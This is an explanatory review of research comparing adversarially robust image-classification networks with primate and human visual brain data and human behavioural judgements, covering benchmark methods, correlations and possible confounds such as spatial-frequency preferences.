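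The readout, which fits a network's features to the brain data, contributes a lot to such scores. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) found that trained networks explained 57% more of the explainable variance in human inferior temporal cortex than untrained ones. Fitting the features to the brain data improved the match by another 124%. Networks with quite different features can therefore get similar scores.

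Some benchmarks don't use a readout. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how much the brain's responses to each pair of images differ, then do the same for the network. The score is high if the pairs with the most different brain responses also have the most different network responses.

Behavioural benchmarks compare a network's answers with people's, often on distorted photographs, sketches or silhouettes. One common measure, error consistency, is high if the network and the person fail on the same images. Two observers who are usually right will agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts this expected agreement:

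$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80% of the images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they agree on 84% instead, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

Brain-Score also has what it calls engineering benchmarks, which mostly measure accuracy on photographs with blur, noise or other distortions.

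### Early results from V1 and IT

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, reported one of the clearest results in favour of robust networks. They used existing recordings of 166 V1 neurons in two macaques that had viewed 6,250 natural and synthetic images for 60 milliseconds each. They fitted a readout to each of 40 ImageNet networks, 14 of which were robust, mostly through adversarial training or a variant of it.

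Across the 40 networks, accuracy on adversarial examples correlated at 0.77 with the V1 score, so the two shared about 60% of their variance. A correlation like this can come entirely from the difference between the 26 standard networks and the 14 robust ones, so it doesn't show that the most robust of the 14 predicted V1 best.

Comparisons between networks of the same design are stronger evidence because adversarial training is then the main difference. Kong and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and a standard ResNet-18 with one adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255. Both robust networks predicted V1 significantly better than their standard counterparts, and the improvement held over a wide range of training budgets.

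The result is limited to an early stage of vision. V1 neurons respond to simple local patterns, such as edges of a particular orientation and width. A network could represent these patterns the way a monkey does and still combine them into objects differently.

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex and then measured their robustness. The usual experiment does the reverse, making networks robust and then measuring how well they match the brain. They reported that training on the recordings made the networks more robust and their behaviour closer to people's. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across networks, but the link could run in only one direction, because matching IT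 might make a network robust through features that adversarial training never produces.

Other attempts to make networks more robust by modelling them on the brain have had mixed results. Kong and colleagues cite work in which training networks to match recordings from mouse V1 made them more robust, and work in which training them to match macaque V1 helped with common distortions such as noise. Dapello and others put a fixed simulation of V1 in front of ordinary networks, which improved their accuracy under small attacks, but adversarially trained networks did better under larger ones.

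Later researchers could not run AutoAttack on these networks because the simulated V1 interferes with the gradients. They suspected that the earlier tests had overestimated the networks' robustness. Their suspicion is reasonable given the history of gradient masking, but they had no AutoAttack results to confirm it.

### A comparison of 144 networks

Hoak, Li and McDaniel, who raised that suspicion, also made the broadest comparison so far. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (latest version January 2026) compares the scores of 144 ImageNet networks from Brain-Score on 105 benchmarks with their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how much of the variance in robust accuracy each average score explains.

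| Attack budget (ℓ∞) | Average neural score | Average behavioural score | Average engineering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 1/255 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

None of the three relationships is statistically significant at the largest budget. Hoak and colleagues had reported maximum shares of 13%, 7% and 27% in a 2025 version with 118 networks, so the relationships weakened when they enlarged the sample.

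These shares are far below the 60% in the V1 study, but the mix of networks could explain part of the gap. Suppose robustness were a yes-or-no property, a fraction q of the networks had it, and those networks scored d standard deviations higher on a benchmark. Robustness would then explain

$$R^2 = \frac{q(1-q)\,d^2}{1 + q(1-q)\,d^2}$$

of the variance in scores. In the V1 study, 14 of 40 networks were robust, so an advantage of 1.5 standard deviations would explain 34%. If only 7 of 144 networks were robust, the same advantage would explain 9%. Only some of the networks in the larger study had adversarial training, probably a small minority. Its weak correlations are therefore compatible with a substantial advantage for robust networks.

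The attacks were also very small, changing each pixel value by at most 1 grey level, whereas attacks on robust ImageNet networks usually allow changes of up to 4. Hoak and colleagues chose weak attacks because stronger ones would have pushed too many networks towards zero accuracy, leaving little difference between them.

At a quarter of a grey level, a standard network still withstands the attack on many photographs, and its robust accuracy partly reflects how well it classifies photographs overall. This would explain why the engineering scores, which mostly measure accuracy, had the strongest relationship with robust accuracy at the smallest budget and lost most of it at the largest. The study is therefore more informative about differences among networks with little robustness than about how standard networks differ from adversarially trained ones.

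The averages also combine benchmarks that correlate positively with robust accuracy and benchmarks that correlate negatively. Among the neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT had the strongest positive correlations at the smaller budgets. At the largest budget, the benchmark with the strongest positive correlation measured how well networks predict V2 responses to natural-looking textures. Benchmarks based on human brain scans tended to have the most negative correlations.

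Among the engineering benchmarks, the relationship stayed strongest under larger attacks for those that test whether a network classifies by shape or by texture. These benchmarks use pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Hoak and colleagues conclude that making networks handle shape and texture more like people do is a promising route to robustness.

Even the strongest single benchmarks seem to have correlations of only about 0.4, or about 16% of the variance. The 105 benchmarks and three budgets give 315 correlations, about 16 of which would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The direction of causation is also unclear. Adversarial training could make networks both more robust and more reliant on shape, so teaching a network to rely on shape might not make it robust.

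Hoak and colleagues also found that the robust networks had similar profiles across the benchmarks, while those of non-robust networks varied widely. They infer that robustness depends on a particular kind of similarity to biological vision. But networks with the same design and training would also have similar profiles, whatever the reason for their robustness.

### People's choices

On many of the behavioural benchmarks, networks with higher robust accuracy at the two larger attack budgets tended to match people's answers less well. This may be partly because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and a network that fails on pictures people find easy will often disagree with them. Error consistency corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, but other behavioural benchmarks score the match differently.

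All robust networks have this drawback to some degree, so comparing them only with each other gives a different view. Reznik and colleagues compared the 17 robust networks they tested on pictures designed to make other robust networks disagree. Agreement with people ranged from 61% to 73% and did not correlate significantly with a network's robust accuracy, its accuracy on clean photographs or its size (estimated correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15).

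With 17 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. All 17 also came from near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, which limits how much they differ in robustness. Still, the estimates do not suggest that networks ranked higher on the leaderboard agree more closely with people.

The four networks that Reznik and colleagues used to design the pictures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Each network classified only pictures made with the other three. The ResNet-101 had the lowest robust accuracy of the four (42%) and the Swin-L, a large transformer, had the highest (62%), but the ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than the Swin-L did. This comparison can't isolate the effect of robustness, because the two networks classified somewhat different sets of pictures and also differ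 in design.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that robustness might stop helping because adversarial training controls a network's outputs only within a small distance of the training photographs. It does not directly teach the network where to place the boundaries between classes farther away, even though people can classify many images there.

### Scans of the human brain

McNeal and Ratan Murty showed that two encoding models of the brain can have nearly the same score but very different gradients. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of people who saw each photograph three times in a powerful scanner. They fitted the models on 485 photographs and tested them on 515. For each network, they chose the layer that best predicted the brain area being studied and fitted a readout for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue.

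A middle layer of a ResNet-50 can have 1,024 × 14 × 14 = 200,704 values, each with its own weight in the readout. Data from 485 photographs can't determine that many weights, and many different sets would fit almost equally well. The researchers chose among them with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, but the result can still include wrong weights like the one in the shape-and-texture example.

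McNeal and Ratan Murty divided every prediction score by the highest one and found a variance of only 0.001 across models, or a standard deviation of about 3% of the best score. They describe the adversarially trained networks as about equally accurate. An earlier conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2025), reported that adversarial training lowered the accuracy of brain predictions, but did not say by how much. Neither report found the advantage in prediction that robust networks had in V1.

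The models differed much more in their sensitivity to attack than in their accuracy, with variances of 0.025 and 0.002 in the conference abstract. An image change with an ℓ2 length of only 1 was enough to alter a standard network's predictions substantially. McNeal and colleagues also found that a sparse readout, which uses only a few of a network's features, made the predictions up to 51% more robust without adversarial training and without making them less accurate. The instability therefore comes partly from how researchers fit the readout.

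Perturbations from robust networks transferred better between models, but still worked best on the model that produced them. Each perturbation was a single gradient step, which shows only a model's most sensitive direction, so McNeal and Ratan Murty also compared each model's 50 most sensitive directions. These directions overlapped more between robust networks than between standard ones, where they were almost unrelated.

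This comparison favours the robust networks because they were all ResNet-50s that differed only in their adversarial training, while the standard networks had 14 different designs, including convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on images with text. Networks of one design may share sensitive directions whether or not they are robust. A fairer test would use robust networks of several designs, or several standard ResNet-50s trained from different random starts.

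In another experiment, the researchers chose a target change in the predicted response and increased the budget until each model reached it. Standard networks reached it with changes too faint to see. Robust networks needed much larger changes, which fit what is known about each brain area. For these networks, raising the predicted response of the face area made a picture more face-like, while raising that of the place area turned people into parts of the background.

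These larger perturbations also reliably changed other models' predictions, more than random noise of the same size did. But noise is a weak comparison because it has no structure. A comparison with perturbations from standard networks, enlarged to the same size, would better show whether the advantage comes from robustness or from size.

These predictions remain untested until someone shows the altered images to people in a scanner, as McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge.

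### Benchmark images can change the answer

A network's apparent similarity to the brain can also depend on which images people saw in the scanner. In the conference abstract *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared 70 ImageNet networks with scans of V1, V2, V4 and IT, some taken while people viewed natural images and others while they viewed synthetic ones.

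Robustness here means effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a network is on unfamiliar kinds of image than its accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. This is different from resistance to attacks. Suppose networks that classify 76% of ordinary photographs correctly usually get 40% on photographs with altered textures. A network that also gets 76% on ordinary photographs but 46% on the altered ones has an effective robustness of 6 points.

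Networks with higher effective robustness to changes in texture were consistently more similar to V1 and V2, whichever images people viewed during the scans. For V4 and IT, similarity was associated with robustness only when people viewed synthetic images. The abstract gives no correlations, so the strength of these relationships is unclear.

If the same holds for adversarial robustness, robust networks could be better at predicting activity in the later visual areas even if scans of people looking at natural photographs don't show it. This would fit the near-equal scores on the Natural Scenes Dataset and the monkey experiments, in which the two kinds of network differed mainly on altered images.

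### Is the resemblance due to coarser vision?

Robust networks might predict V1 better because of a side effect of their training. One candidate is a change in the spatial frequencies they respond to. Spatial frequency describes how finely a pattern varies, so fine stripes and grain have a higher spatial frequency than broad patches of light and dark. If adversarial training makes a network insensitive to fine detail, its units may come to resemble V1 neurons for that reason alone.

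To measure this, Kong and colleagues showed networks striped patches with ten stripe widths and recorded which width excited each unit most. They compared these preferences with published preferences of macaque V1 neurons that respond to the centre of the visual field. Their score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it equals 1 when the distributions match exactly.

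The score rose from 0.763 for the standard ResNet-50 to 0.817 for the robust one, so the largest gap shrank from about 24 percentage points to 18. For ResNet-18, the score rose only from 0.771 to 0.790, a small change given that the score varied by almost 0.04 between random samples of units. Even in the robust networks, many units preferred the finest stripes, which few V1 neurons do.

The published correlations allow a rough test of whether spatial frequency accounts for the link between robustness and V1 prediction. Across the 40 networks, the spatial-frequency score had a correlation of 0.544 with accuracy on adversarial examples and 0.663 with the V1 score. The correlation between robustness and V1 prediction was 0.772. Among networks with the same spatial-frequency score, the expected correlation between robustness and V1 prediction is

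$$\frac{0.772 - 0.544 \times 0.663}{\sqrt{(1-0.544^2)(1-0.663^2)}} \approx 0.65$$

Most of the relationship therefore remains. The explanation could still be right, because the score is a crude summary of what the units respond to, and a better measure might account for more of the relationship. But robust networks seem to resemble V1 in some way that their preferred stripe width doesn't capture.

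Kong and colleagues also examined how a network spreads its activity over different patterns of response. If one ranks these patterns by how much they vary across images, the variance of the nth pattern in V1 falls roughly as

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

The hundredth pattern has a hundredth of the variance of the first when α = 1 and a tenth when α = 0.5, so at the lower α, much more of the activity represents fine detail. According to a theory that Stringer and others developed from recordings in mice, the response of a system with α below 1 can change drastically when an image changes only slightly.

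Adversarial training moved α in the predicted direction, but α remained well below 1. Across the 40 networks, the correlation between α and robustness was only 0.36, and it depended on the regression method used to choose a layer. The theory may explain why robust networks differ from standard ones of the same design, but it poorly predicts which of two different designs is more robust.

A more direct approach is to change a network's spatial-frequency preferences and see whether it becomes robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this for two preferences in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, another conference abstract. One was for low frequencies, which carry an object's overall shape. The other was for a narrow middle band that people rely on to recognize objects, according to a 2023 study by Subramanian and others.

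Shao and colleagues began with networks that had become more robust through training to match scans of the human visual pathway. Networks matched to later visual areas relied more on low frequencies and the middle band, and less on high frequencies. The researchers then trained networks to have these preferences without matching the networks to the brain, either by filtering the training images or by adding noise at the frequencies the network was meant to ignore. None of these networks became more robust or more human-like in how they represented images.

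The abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how closely the imposed preferences matched those of the brain-trained networks. The result also concerns human scans, not recordings from macaque V1. Still, the result suggests that the shift towards coarser patterns is a by-product of whatever makes a network both robust and more like the brain. One could test this for V1 by giving a standard ResNet-50 the same frequency preferences as a robust one and fitting both to the same neurons. If the standard network predicted V1 just as well but was still easy to attack, the robust network's advantage would come from its preference for coarser patterns rather than from robustness itself.
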